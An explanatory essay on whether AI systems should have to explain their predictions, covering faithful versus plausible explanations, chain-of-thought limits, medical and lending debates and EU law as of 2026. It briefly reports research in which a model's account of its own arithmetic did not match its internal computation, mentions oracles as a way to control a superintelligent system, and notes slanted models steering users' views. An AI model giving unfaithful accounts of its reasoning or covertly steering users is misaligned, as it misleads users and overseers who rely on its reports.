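# Requiring AI systems to explain their predictions: reasons, caveats and known failure modes

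## What an AI oracle is and what explaining a prediction means

An AI oracle is an AI system that people use for its answers or predictions without being able to follow how it works inside. A chemist might use one to predict the shape of a molecule, or a bank might use one to estimate the odds that a borrower will stop paying. The user then has to decide how much to rely on the output, often with no way to check it first. One response is a duty to explain, which requires whoever builds or runs the system to supply something more with the answer, such as the reasons for it or a warning about the cases in which the system tends to go wrong.

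People wanted explanations from AI systems before the current ones existed. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis because people had written those rules by hand. Most current systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers. A training procedure adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit the training examples. Nobody writes rules for these networks, so they can't list the rules behind an output as MYCIN could. Much of the research in explainable AI looks for other ways to explain their outputs.

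### Two uses of the word "oracle"

In the sciences, an oracle is an accurate predictor that offers no insight into its predictions. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine a system that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and the function of every protein. They write that scientists would not be satisfied with it, because scientists also want to understand how the predictions come about. In *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024) define an oracle more formally as a black box that accurately predicts empirical data, where a black box is any process that turns inputs into outputs without indicating how the two are linked.

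Both papers use the same real example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. The review *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* (2025) reports that AlphaFold 2's best structures in the CASP14 prediction contest had a median error of 0.96 ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), against 2.8 for the runner-up. A public database now holds AlphaFold's predictions for about 200 million proteins. But AlphaFold does not predict the mechanism by which a protein folds. The review illustrates this with its own small test, which introduced eight mutations into a well-studied protein. Each mutation could completely destabilise the structure in laboratory experiments, yet AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, still predicted something close to the normal shape.

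This opacity is partial. In *AlphaInterp*, Feldman and Skolnick (2026) recorded AlphaFold 3's internal numbers at four points in its computation and tested what information they could read off at each. They also transplanted the internal state from a near-perfect prediction into the processing of unrelated proteins, which made the system's predicted distances for those proteins more certain. Still, they describe the computation as a whole as poorly understood, and a biologist who downloads a predicted structure gets none of this analysis with it.

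The word "oracle" has a separate history in AI safety, where it means an AI that only answers questions. The *Oracle AI* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum on AI and rationality, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, examines oracles as a way of controlling a system more intelligent than people. Such a system could do great harm if its goals were flawed, so its designers would confine it to answering questions, but the paper finds that even this raises considerable difficulties. The LessWrong entry distinguishes several kinds of oracle, including predictors, which produce probabilities for future data, and advisors, which work out what their users ought to do.

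These definitions differ: scientists use "oracle" to mean that nobody can see how the answer came about, while Bostrom uses it to mean that the system can only answer questions. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the pocket calculator as an example of a narrow oracle, even though engineers understand every step a calculator takes. A duty to explain concerns the overlap between the two uses, where people consult a system for its answers and cannot follow how it reaches them. The system need not be superhuman or always right.

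### A refused loan, with and without additions

An invented case shows what a system could supply. A lender's model reads an application and predicts a 31% chance of default, meaning that the applicant will fail to repay. The lender refuses anyone above 25%. The bare answer reads:

> Estimated chance of default: 31%. Application refused.

The applicant cannot check the 31% estimate. The lender can hardly check it either, because it never learns whether a person it turned away would have repaid. Even if it had made the loan and been repaid, that would not have shown the estimate was wrong, because a 31% chance of default leaves a 69% chance of repayment.

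*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. This definition is deliberately broad, so when drafting a requirement it helps to distinguish at least four things a system can give with an answer.

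| Addition | What it is | What the applicant or loan officer might read |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The record of intermediate steps that a system writes before its answer | "Monthly income 3,000. Existing debt payments 1,260, which is 42% of income. Two late payments in the past year. Credit history of 14 months. Estimate: 31%." |
| Stated reasons | The explanation that a system gives in words for its answer | "The estimate is high mainly because debt payments take up 42% of income and two recent payments were late." |
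| Caveat | A statement, attached to one answer, of how uncertain it is or where it may not hold | "The credit history is short. The true figure could plausibly lie between 22% and 40%." |
| Known failure mode | A kind of case in which the system tends to go wrong | "This model tends to overestimate default among self-employed applicants with seasonal income." |

A trace and a set of stated reasons can look alike, but the system writes the trace while working out its answer, and the trace may run to many pages and include false starts. Stated reasons are a short selection for a reader, and the system can write them after the answer is fixed.

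Caveats and failure modes are also easy to confuse. The caveat in the table applies only to this applicant's file. It matters to the decision because the range from 22% to 40% includes the lender's 25% limit. The failure mode is a general problem with the model, and the developer would have found it by testing the model on many past borrowers. A warning about it would be true whoever applied, but it matters to this applicant only if she is self-employed.

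AlphaFold's users already receive both caveats and known failure modes. EMBL-EBI's *pLDDT*, a training page from the European Bioinformatics Institute, describes a numerical caveat, the confidence score from 0 to 100 that AlphaFold 2 attaches to each building block of a predicted protein. A score above 90 marks the most reliable class of prediction, and a score below 50 typically means that the region is disordered or that the system had too little information. EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* lists failure modes. On one benchmark, 4.4% of the small molecules that AlphaFold 3 predicted violated chirality, the left- or right-handedness of a molecule. Users can need the failure modes even when the score gives no warning. AlphaFold 2 predicts a folded shape for a protein called 4E-BP2 with high confidence, but EMBL-EBI explains that in nature the protein takes that shape only when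 it is bound to a partner.

A system might also decline to answer, and its refusal can itself be an explanation. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a program for identifying birds that receives a photograph of an apple and reports that it can find no bird.

### Causes and justifications

"Why was I refused?" can be a question about causes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "explanation" in this sense, to mean an account of why and how a model produced a particular output. In the loan case, such an account would name whatever raised the estimate to 31%.

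The applicant may instead be asking for a justification, meaning good grounds for refusing her. The answer then has to cover matters outside the model, including why the lender set its limit at 25% and whether the law allows it to use the information it used. The cause of the estimate and the justification for the refusal can differ. If the applicant's postcode had driven the estimate, saying so would be a correct explanation but perhaps a very poor justification. A heavy debt burden may be a respectable ground for refusing a loan even if it had no influence on the model's figure. Barez and colleagues allow for this difference when they discuss soundness, by which they mean that reasoning meets standards such as logical correctness or legal constraints. They do not strictly require soundness for a faithful account, because the model's own reasoning may have been bad.

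Explaining why the model predicted default doesn't explain why the borrower would default. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that when a model predicts a human choice, an explanation may accurately describe the model's computation but not how the person decided. For example, the lender's model might give weight to late payments because they often accompany job loss, even if the late payments themselves don't stop anyone from repaying.

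A correct decision does not guarantee a correct explanation. Phillips and colleagues distinguish decision accuracy, whether the system's judgement is right, from explanation accuracy, whether the explanation correctly describes how the system reached that judgement. A model's judgement about a borrower can be right even if the explanation is false, or wrong even if the explanation is true.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

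The standard terms for this problem come from research on language software. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper points to systems in which a separate component, trained on examples of explanations, writes a text to go with each prediction. This training favours convincing text and does not guarantee that the text is faithful.

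Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reasoned. They write that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge acts on it with legal consequences. An unconvincing explanation would at least have made the judge more cautious.

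An explanation can help its reader without being faithful, as the same paper shows with a hypothetical system that highlights parts of a text. The system highlights random but meaningful words when its answer is right, and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked. Asking readers whether an explanation seems right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. The sentence about debt payments in the loan table is plausible, but it is faithful only if the debt payments actually raised the estimate.

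Perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary with the task and even the individual input. Barez and colleagues consider an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to guide the decision, even if it doesn't account for every internal computation.

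### Why a reasoning trace is not a recording

Many of the oracles people now consult are language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in a text and calculates how likely each possible token (a word or a piece of one) is to come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before it answers.

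Barez and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle whose two shorter sides measure 5 and 12 centimetres. The model typically writes that it needs the third side, adds 25 and 144 to get 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30 centimetres. Intermediate steps like these often improve the answer, and they also give the reader something to check.

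Order matters here. Writing *x* for the question, *t* for the trace and *y* for the answer, *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on explainable AI for mobile networks, sets out the process as

p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) · p(y | x, t)

The model first generates a trace from the question, then generates an answer from both the question and the trace. Because the trace comes first, it can influence the answer, unlike a justification fitted to a finished prediction.

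However, the model can reach the answer with little use of the trace, because the question *x* is still present in the last term of the formula. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) explains that each token of the trace becomes part of the input for the model's later calculations. This gives the model additional computing steps and a kind of memory, but the later calculations may not use what the trace contains.

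The network also does an enormous amount of arithmetic between one token and the next, but the trace contains only the tokens, which the model produces the same way it produces any other text. Training does not necessarily make the trace an accurate account of that arithmetic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that evaluations of a chain of thought usually check the answer and do not require the model's description of itself to be accurate.

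A trace can be useful even when it is far from a proper derivation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on worked solutions to school arithmetic problems, with a tenth of the tokens in certain sentences randomly shuffled. These models answered almost as accurately as models trained on clean solutions, yet none of their traces passed a validity check. The paper cautions that an invalid trace does not prove that no useful reasoning took place inside the model, and it did not measure whether the traces were faithful.

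Researchers have compared a model's account of how it did one sum with its internal computation. Barez and colleagues report that Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60, while other parts calculated the sum. When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one, and did not mention the lookup table.

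## When to demand reasons and when accuracy is enough

A system's stated reasons can be false even when its answer is right, so it is fair to ask why anyone should require them. Producing them takes effort, and the most accurate system available is sometimes one that nobody can explain. Some writers care mainly about scientific progress, and others about the person who has been denied a loan. A good argument about requiring reasons in science doesn't always apply to loan decisions, or the reverse.

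### Deutsch's oracle

The physicist Deutsch, in *The Theory of Everything*, imagines that an extraterrestrial scientist gives us a machine that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but explains nothing. He uses the example to argue against instrumentalism, the view that a scientific theory is only a tool for making predictions. If that were right, once we had the machine we would have no further use for theories, except as entertainment.

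Deutsch asks how anyone would use the oracle to build an interstellar spaceship. It could predict how a flight would go, but only once somebody had come up with a design and a flight plan. If it predicted an explosion on takeoff, the engineers would not learn from it how to prevent one. They would have to understand how the ship was supposed to work before they could look for the cause. Deutsch concludes that the oracle would replace experiments, but that people would need theories as much as before.

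Blind search works when there are few options and each question takes little effort. The engineers could not rely on asking about millions of designs until one of them flew, because a spaceship has far too many possible designs. To narrow them down, they would need some idea of how a spaceship works. Deutsch makes a similar point about scientific theories. Nobody has tested whether eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold, because nobody has an explanation of how it could, and there are infinitely many untested ideas like it.

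The argument applies best to systems that only predict, such as AlphaFold or the lender's model, because a language model can also propose a design or a repair. It concerns what inquirers need in general, so it does not require every answer to come with an explanation. Deutsch treats weather forecasting as a near-exception, though he thinks only a complete and perfect forecast could do without explanations. Real forecasts are imperfect, and the reasons behind them help people decide what to do. For example, he would take more precautions if tomorrow's wind came from a distant hurricane than if it came from a nearby area of high pressure.

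### Intellectual debt

Relying on an answer before anyone can explain it creates what some writers call intellectual debt, which is common in medicine. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) gives the standard example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain.

Relying on an answer without knowing why it works may be well worthwhile. It becomes a problem when circumstances change, because people can't easily tell when the answer will stop working. Grote raises this concern in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that opacity in medical AI is a problem in so far as it threatens a model's ability to work under new conditions or the quality of the decisions that doctors and machines make together.

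Debts can also build up between systems. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two Amazon sellers offering an ordinary book about flies for $1.7 million and $2.1 million. One seller repeatedly set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, so each round raised both prices by roughly 27%. Both rules were simple, and an explanation of either one alone would have sounded sensible, but together they pushed the prices up without limit.

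It would have been absurd to refuse aspirin for a century because nobody could explain how it worked, as critics of requiring explanations usually point out. This suggests a modest duty that doesn't require an explanation with every answer. A hospital could record which decisions depend on answers that nobody can explain, and researchers could try to explain the most important ones first.

### Finding mistakes and contesting decisions

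A well-known medical case shows how an explanation can expose a mistake. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could go home would have turned away high-risk patients.

The network was trained to predict who dies under ordinary care, which is different from deciding whom to send home. A defender of opaque models can argue that its predictions were right, and that testing it on the actual decision would have revealed the problem without any explanation. But somebody would have had to think of that test, and seeing that asthma lowers the predicted risk could prompt a doctor to do so.

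Reasons also help the person the prediction is about. Suppose the loan applicant learns that her debt payments, 1,260 a month or 42% of her income, pushed up her estimate. If 400 of that is for a car loan she has already paid off, the true share is about 29%, and she can report a specific error to the lender that she couldn't have identified from the 31% estimate alone.

A list of the data would have been enough to correct that error. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that errors of reasoning are different. An applicant may accept every fact in her file and still object to what the lender concluded from them, and for that she needs to know what led to the decision. Buijsman is less confident that explanations help developers repair a system. Some causes are clear without special tools, as when Tesla's driving software mistook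 the full moon for an orange traffic light. For subtler errors, developers can often do little except retrain the model on different data, even if they know what went wrong.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan, whose arguments Buijsman reviews, doubts that anyone needs explanations to find discrimination. An auditor can compare a lender's refusals across groups, and techniques for correcting a bias don't require an explanation of the model. There is evidence for her view, since Da Silva (2023) notes in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* that Obermeyer and colleagues found biases in a system that was not explainable. But statistics about thousands of applicants can't show whether the system made a mistake about one of them. Buijsman accepts that information about a system's goals, performance and known biases gives people a basis for challenging the system as a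 whole, but he thinks they still need reasons to challenge a single decision.

### Reasons owed to the people affected

The arguments so far are about explanations as a means to better results. Other philosophers think that institutions owe people reasons even if the results stay the same. Kate Vredenburgh bases this on a right to informed self-advocacy. In Buijsman's summary of her view, people need to understand the rules institutions apply to them so that they can plan ahead and hold someone to account after a mistake.

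Lazar (2024) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that an agency or company that uses AI to govern people must be able to explain its decisions. It can shape their lives, while they have no similar power over it. In his view, such power is normally acceptable only if the institution follows proper procedures and has the right to exercise it, and the public needs explanations to check both. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. None of them can prove the appointment, so a resident has no reason to obey one who orders her to pick something up.

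Lazar thinks that institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community, and that they must be able to give one when asked but need not attach one to every decision. They have to say which rules they applied, what evidence they used and who authorised the decision, but they need not describe the model's internal arithmetic. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent out thousands of demands for the repayment of welfare benefits. An explanation of this sort revealed that the system averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied.

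Da Silva examines a related argument from public reason, the principle that people who hold political power must justify its use with reasons that everyone affected could reasonably accept. Jocelyn Maclure concludes from this principle that the law should require organisations to explain algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. Da Silva replies that medicine already gives public reasons for using things that nobody fully understands. A new device typically goes through clinical trials and a safety review, and professional guidelines govern how doctors use it. On his view, public reason requires an institution to justify using a system, even if the system itself remains opaque.

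Lazar and Da Silva are closer than they first appear, since neither demands an account of how the network works inside. They differ on how far medicine's safeguards extend. Lazar lists three features that make opacity tolerable in a good hospital: researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have good reasons to trust their doctors, and both doctor and patient want the patient to recover. These safeguards are much weaker for the lender's model. To test the model's refusals, the lender would have to make some risky loans, and its interests differ from the applicant's.

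### Advice that steers its user

An oracle can also influence what its users believe or want. Lazar cites a study in which language models with a built-in slant shifted the views of people who wrote with them. In medicine, Da Silva discusses the worry that a health app might covertly influence people for their own supposed good, or that a doctor might give a system's recommendation too much weight. The recommendation might also not reflect what the patient cares about. A stated reason could help here by revealing, for instance, that a recommendation for surgery assumes the patient wants only to live longer.

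Da Silva nevertheless doubts that explainability is necessary or sufficient to prevent this. Patients make free choices about drugs without knowing how the drugs work, and a fully explained recommendation can still ignore their wishes.

A system that can steer people with its answers can also do so with its reasons. In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) warn that users may come to trust a language model because of its facile explanations, and may then demand fewer explanations later. Requiring reasons could make the steering more effective if nobody tests whether those reasons are faithful.

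### The medical case for accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London gave one of the best-known arguments against the duty to explain in 2019. He pointed out that medicine often uses treatments whose mechanisms are unknown. Doctors have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, but they still aren't certain why it works. In such a field, putting explanations ahead of accuracy can leave diseases undiagnosed or lead to unnecessary tests. Hatherley and colleagues quote him as calling a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless some benefit offsets those risks.

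The comparison with lithium is inexact. A psychiatrist can't say how lithium works, but she can say she prescribed it because her patient has bipolar disorder and trials found that it helps people with that diagnosis. If she prescribes it because an opaque model recommended it, she may lose that explanation as well. London's side can reasonably reply that if a trial found that patients did better when their doctors followed the model's advice, she could give that as an equivalent explanation.

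Durán and Jongsma defend a similar position, under which a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose because the system that calculated it is reliable. Buijsman explains that their standard for reliability is demanding. A system that scored people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail it even with good test results, because expert knowledge doesn't support a link between faces and criminality.

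Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate system doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. Doctors may avoid a system they can't interpret, or respond badly to its output. A less accurate system that they understand could then do more good, in which case a prejudice in favor of black boxes could be lethal. Trials could settle this for a given system if they measure patients' health as well as diagnostic accuracy.

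Even so, current explanations may not help. Da Silva reports several criticisms that Ghassemi and colleagues made in 2021. Many tools show what was relevant to a result, but not why or whether it should have been. Heatmaps, for example, colour the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Doctors supply the missing reasons themselves, and can use the tool to justify a decision they would have made anyway. Some methods also use a second, simpler model to approximate the first, so either model can introduce errors.

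Buijsman accepts that people often do no better with such explanations. He notes that these people are also no better at predicting the system's outputs, and concludes that the explanations gave them no understanding. If he is right, we can learn little from the studies about what a good explanation would achieve. He can point to a few experiments in which explanations tailored to the task did help, but they are weak evidence for requiring explanations everywhere now.

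### The double-standard objection

People are not very good at explaining their decisions either. Hatherley and colleagues quote Zerilli and others as saying that people are frequently mistaken about their real motives and invent reasons afterwards. A loan officer may sincerely blame an applicant's debts when he was reacting to her accent. If we accept people's decisions despite this, demanding more from a machine looks like a double standard.

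Lazar replies that institutions can explain their decisions without analysing anyone's private motives. A bank can say what procedure it followed, what evidence it considered and whether it treated similar applicants alike. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, adds that the demand for justification already varies among people and is very high in legal decisions and safety-critical work. He asks that people who use an AI be able to explain the decisions they base on it, but he does not expect the AI to explain its own reasoning.

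The objection therefore succeeds against a demand for every cause of an output, which no human decision-maker could meet. It is much weaker against a demand for rules and evidence. If a bank's officers must give reasons for a refusal, excusing the bank when it uses a model would itself be a double standard.

Müller also distinguishes kinds of opacity that need different remedies. In shallow opacity, the institution could find out the reasons but tells the customer only that "the system has decided". A duty to explain can remove this fairly easily. In standard black-box opacity, the experts don't know the reasons either, and in deep opacity they couldn't find them even with their best efforts. Requiring a bank to disclose reasons that nobody can find would only encourage it to invent some.

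### Why some trust is unavoidable

Truong and colleagues argue that explanation can fail even between honest, capable people who want it to succeed. In their mathematical model, the explainer's knowledge is a network of concepts, and the listener shares some of them. To explain a new concept, the explainer must find a shared one and build a path from it to the new one. If *N* is the number of concepts in the explainer's network and *K* is the number that the listener shares, the expected number of attempts is

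N / (K + 1)

If the explainer and listener share 4 of 1,000 concepts, the explainer needs 200 attempts on average to find one they share. If they share 99, she needs 10. Each attempt takes time, and each failure suggests that they may have less in common than they thought. It can therefore be rational to give up before finding a shared concept, even though one exists. The listener must then either trust the explainer or do without the answer.

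The formula assumes that every concept links directly to every other and that the explainer has no idea which ones the listener shares, though a good teacher can usually guess. But the model also assumes that the listener will accept an explanation of any length, which makes explaining easier than it is in practice. The argument makes it plausible that requiring explanations can't remove the need for trust, but it includes no estimate of how often explanations of AI systems fail. Truong and colleagues regard trust as an inferior substitute, because someone who merely trusts an answer can't adapt it to a new problem.

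### A calculation over 1,000 cases

Buijsman's main reply to the defenders of accuracy uses their own standard. If only outcomes matter, the relevant measure is the number of wrong final decisions. In high-stakes settings, a person usually makes the final decision after seeing the system's answer, and may ignore a good system or follow a bad answer.

Whether explanations make up for lower accuracy depends heavily on the reviewer, as an invented example shows. Suppose an opaque system is right in 95% of 1,000 cases and its users accept every answer, leaving 50 errors. A system that explains its answers is right in only 92%, so it makes 80 errors, but its explanations help a reviewer catch half of them, leaving 40. The reviewer will also overturn some of the 920 right answers by mistake.

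| Arrangement | Errors left in place | Right answers overturned | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque system, no review | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Explained system, reviewer overturns 2% of right answers | 40 | about 18 | about 58 |
| Explained system, reviewer overturns 1% of right answers | 40 | about 9 | about 49 |

Writing *f* for the share of right answers that the reviewer overturns, the two systems break even when

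40 + 920f = 50

which gives a value of *f* near 1.1%. A reviewer who catches half of all errors sounds impressive, but a small rate of false alarms cancels the benefit, because there are so many more right answers than wrong ones.

Other assumptions would change the result. If the explained system were also 95% accurate, the reviewer could overturn up to 2.6% of right answers before doing net harm. This case matters because, as Buijsman notes, studies have not found a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The opaque system may also have a reviewer. If she caught 5 of its 50 errors but overturned 10 of its 950 right answers, there would be 55 wrong decisions, five more than without review. The table also counts every error equally, although missing a cancer and ordering an unnecessary scan do different amounts of harm.

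Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better outcomes, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. He prefers to give the system a different job. He describes an insurer whose model automatically pays claims that score well and passes the rest to an employee, who judges them without its help, so somebody can explain every rejection. The lender could likewise approve everyone below 25% automatically and send the others to a loan officer who never sees the estimate. One weakness is that the officer would know why she had been sent the file. The lender would also have to check that her decisions were no worse than the model's.

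### Conditions for and against a duty

How strong the case is depends on where people use the system and what they can check.

| Condition | Favours a duty to explain | Favours relying on tested accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | An error could cost someone a home, medical treatment or their freedom | An error is cheap and easy to undo |
| Feedback | Users learn whether an answer was right years later, or never | Users soon learn whether it was right |
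| Stability | The people or circumstances may differ from those in the tests | The tests match the actual use, and someone repeats them |
| Appeal | The person affected has a right to challenge the decision | Nobody needs to contest an individual answer |

Feedback is especially important, because we can rely on accuracy alone only if somebody knows how accurate the system is. Nobody knows how accurate the loan model is for applicants the lender refused. A recession could also make the old accuracy figures useless, so all four conditions favour giving the applicant reasons. A rain forecast is at the other extreme, since anyone can check it by the next day.

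High stakes alone don't determine whether a system should have to explain its predictions. If good trials have established that a cancer-screening system improves patients' health, it would be hard to defend insisting on one that explains its predictions but misses more cancers. Secrecy can matter too, because people may game a system once they know how it works. Lazar proposes giving the explanation to public representatives who can examine it on everyone's behalf. That protects the public's interest in oversight, but an applicant who wants to appeal a refusal still needs to know the reasons for it.

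## What the law requires as of December 2026

No EU, UK or US law requires every AI system to explain every prediction. The existing duties mostly protect people affected by a decision, such as a borrower refused a loan, and they fall on the organisation that made the decision or supplied the system. Nobody has to give a biologist reasons for a predicted protein structure. The EU's AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service only for scientific research.

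### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A controller may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own point of view and contest the decision.

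Under Article 15(1)(h), she can also ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and for the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The controller normally has one month to reply. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, but when the AI Act was close to adoption, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, thought the debate had shifted in favour of such a right.

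A company that only sells scores can owe the explanation, even if another company makes the decision. According to Mondaq's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that an automated credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The ruling largely prevents companies from using the word "solely" to avoid the law by having one company calculate the score and another make the decision.

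### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The leading case on what the controller must explain is *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused the customer, CK, a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. The contract was worth €10 a month, according to a summary by the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The Administrative Court in Vienna then asked the Court of Justice what such information has to contain.

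The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it must also enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Providing a complex formula or describing every computing step does not meet this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different, which is a form of counterfactual explanation.

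The Court also ruled that a controller cannot simply refuse to give an explanation because it believes one would reveal a trade secret. Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* (2025) explains that the controller must disclose the secret to the competent court or supervisory authority. That body then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. datenschutz notizen reports that an Austrian provision giving companies more protection was unlawful under EU law. When there is a dispute, the procedure also lets an official compare the real formula with the explanation the company gave, but no such check happens otherwise.

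These rules may change. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that a draft regulation amending the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026.

### A separate right for consumer loans

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, also gives borrowers a right to an explanation. Member states had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. If a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18 lets the consumer ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. The consumer can also give their view and ask the lender to review the decision.

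This duty applies in more cases than the GDPR's because the assessment only has to *involve* automated processing. A lender therefore can't avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal.

### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides duties mainly between providers and deployers. Under the definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A lender that buys a credit model is a deployer, and one that builds its own is usually both a provider and a deployer.

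The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit assessment. Kowalski notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk. If the final guidelines keep this rule, a lender can't avoid the classification by involving an employee in the decision.

*Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to give the deployer (here, the lender) instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. "When appropriate", the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups. A tendency to overestimate the risk of default among self-employed applicants with seasonal income would belong here. The instructions must also describe the system's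 technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 13 gives the applicant no right to see any of this information.

The European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person claim an explanation from the deployer of an Annex III system if the deployer based a decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article sets no deadline for the reply, and it excludes systems used in critical infrastructure.

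The required explanation is closer to the institutional account that Lazar defends than to a description of the model's computation. A lender could explain that the model's estimate exceeded 25%, which triggered an automatic refusal, and then list the main facts behind the decision. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, asks for more in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), arguing that the explanation must let consumers challenge the decision effectively.

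Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law already provides the right to an explanation. The GDPR will often provide it when a refusal is fully automated, and the Consumer Credit Directive may provide most of it for consumer loans.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in the summer of 2026 through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council took its decision on 29 June (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The law is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July.

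It moved the main high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. For AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 13.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. It is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not affect. The *Article 86* page at artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the Act, gives the same date.

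Even so, an applicant who relied on Article 86 today could face two difficulties. The first is that the postponed rules include Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that its model isn't legally high-risk yet. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay it.

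The other difficulty is the grace period in Article 111(2). For high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. Operators include deployers, so on a literal reading Article 86 doesn't apply to a lender already using its model until someone significantly redesigns it. The Omnibus's recital on the grace period mainly concerns providers and their products, which gives the applicant some support for reading the exemption more narrowly, but the GDPR is the safer basis for her claim.

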